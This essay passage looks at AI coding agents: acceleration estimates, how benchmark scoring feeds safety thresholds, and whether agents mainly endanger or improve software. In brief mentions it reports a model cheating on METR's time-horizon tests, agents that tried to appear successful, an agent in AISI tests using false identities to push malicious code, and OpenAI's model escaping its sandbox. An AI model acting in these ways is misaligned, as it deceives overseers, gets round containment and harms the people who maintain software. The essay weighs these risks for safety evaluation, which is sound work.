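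Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calibration, and one uncertain input can reverse its result. They also cite an estimate that algorithms have become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a 9% gain would exceed it. But spending on AI agents for research has recently soared, which would raise the threshold. The gain per point also seems to be growing as models improve. The 9% is therefore weak evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration had begun, and a poor basis for predicting next year. Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 also found no sustained twofold acceleration.

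People may continue to limit progress long after engineering skill stops doing so. Researchers still need computing power to try out ideas, and some improvements have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed, however good the agent. Cunningham and colleagues think the first acceleration could be confined to tasks that software can check, such as coding and mathematics. These tasks include bug repairs with good tests, but not decisions about which features a project should have. Agents could therefore become much better at resolving issues without gaining the judgment that Kirgis and colleagues found missing.

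### What a wrong score would do to a safety decision

AI companies use coding and research tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their safety frameworks are published commitments to take certain precautions when a model has certain dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, treats a model as high-risk for self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model at the next level could carry out AI research by itself or make progress several times as fast.

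No benchmark measures either level directly, so a company has to infer them from test results, staff surveys and its own rate of progress. This evidence often conflicts. Cunningham and colleagues review published assessments in which recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on a well-defined optimisation problem, but failed most of the difficult debugging tasks.

METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when counting the model's cheating as failure and 71 hours when leaving the cheating out. If a company required stricter security once a model's time horizon passed 40 hours, the choice of scoring rule would decide whether it added safeguards. Both figures are arithmetically correct, so the company would need to settle the rule before it saw the result.

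A score can be too high because the model remembered the fixes or looked them up. The company might then delay a useful model or pay for protection it doesn't yet need, and after several false alarms its staff might stop taking the threshold seriously. If the tests reject correct work or the harness is poor, the score can be too low, and the company might give the model broad access to its systems without adequate monitoring. A score that is too low is usually worse, because a delay can end as soon as someone corrects the score, while a stolen model or a corrupted training run may be impossible to undo.

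Saturated benchmarks also make it harder to show that models can't yet replace an engineer. When the best models failed most SWE-bench tasks, their low scores were good evidence of this. A score of 99% provides no such evidence, though it doesn't prove that a model can replace an engineer either. Companies then have to rely more on harder tests with few tasks, or on surveys of their own staff.

Agents may also write some of the software that runs these tests. A faulty merge in that software could make an unsafe model look safe, so companies have good reason to review it more strictly than their other code.

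### Mainly a danger

Those who expect mostly harm can grant that agents are as careful as experts, because their argument rests on volume, shared errors and attackers' ability to use the same skills. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that fixing them quickly enough has become the harder problem. An attacker with a comparable model would need only one unfixed vulnerability. Agents can also keep trying with little effort, while each attempt takes up some maintainer's time. For example, an agent in AISI's tests used false identities to press for approval of malicious code.

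This view is strongest for software that many people depend on and few people maintain. It is weaker where the software's owner controls both the agents and the updates, because the owner can use the same search to find vulnerabilities and fix them first. Anthropic's search served defenders because of Anthropic's choice about who got access to the model, and other developers may choose differently.

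### Mainly better-maintained software

The opposing view starts from the poor state of existing software. Most projects have old bugs that nobody wants to fix, because the work is slow, dull, and requires understanding other people's code. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. In practice nobody would have done it, so the fixes should be compared with leaving the errors in place.

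In the earlier model, a 5% fault rate with 60% of faults missed means that 3% of changes introduce a harmful fault. The software improves on balance if more than 3% of changes each remove an equally harmful existing fault. The number of changes doesn't affect this threshold, but ten times as many changes would make the software improve or deteriorate ten times as fast.

A team can stay above the threshold by choosing which work to give agents. One person supervised Anthropic's 800 fixes, and success was easy to measure because the errors either stopped or didn't. Repairs to known vulnerabilities have similar advantages. New features have fewer, and much of the recent growth in commits went to new projects, which have no old faults to remove. The argument that agents improve maintenance is therefore convincing for repairs but doesn't extend to everything they write. It also depends on Anthropic's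 account of its own product.

### Review and permissions before skill

A third view is that an agent's skill matters less than what it can do without approval. Companies don't let even their best engineers change a live payment system alone, because experts make mistakes too. An excellent agent with unlimited access can cause an outage with one command, which is worse than the reviewers' time wasted by a mediocre agent that can only propose changes.

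*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) supports this view. It examined 547 confirmed safety failures of coding agents that users had reported on GitHub, and found that the most consequential ones happened during ordinary work, when agents misread instructions, didn't check their surroundings or tried to appear successful. Limits on access would reduce the damage from all three without anyone having to predict which will occur. But the sample favours accidents, because users report what they notice in their own sessions, and a successful attacker would try not to be noticed.

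Agents' skill still affects safety in two ways. If agents make few mistakes, reviewers can concentrate on the changes that could do most harm, whereas frequent mistakes overwhelm any review. But more capable agents are also better at getting around restrictions. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, found a way out of its sandbox after earlier models had given up. Permissions that were adequate for one generation of models may not contain the next, so operators would need to retest them with each new model.

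These views differ mainly over numbers that nobody has published. A project that let agents work on its backlog for a year could count the serious faults they removed and introduced, including those discovered later. If it used strict permissions and independent review for half of the work and its usual rules for the other half, it could see how much the controls changed those counts. Even a large trial would probably miss a rare flaw shared by thousands of projects, so someone would have to look for that separately.
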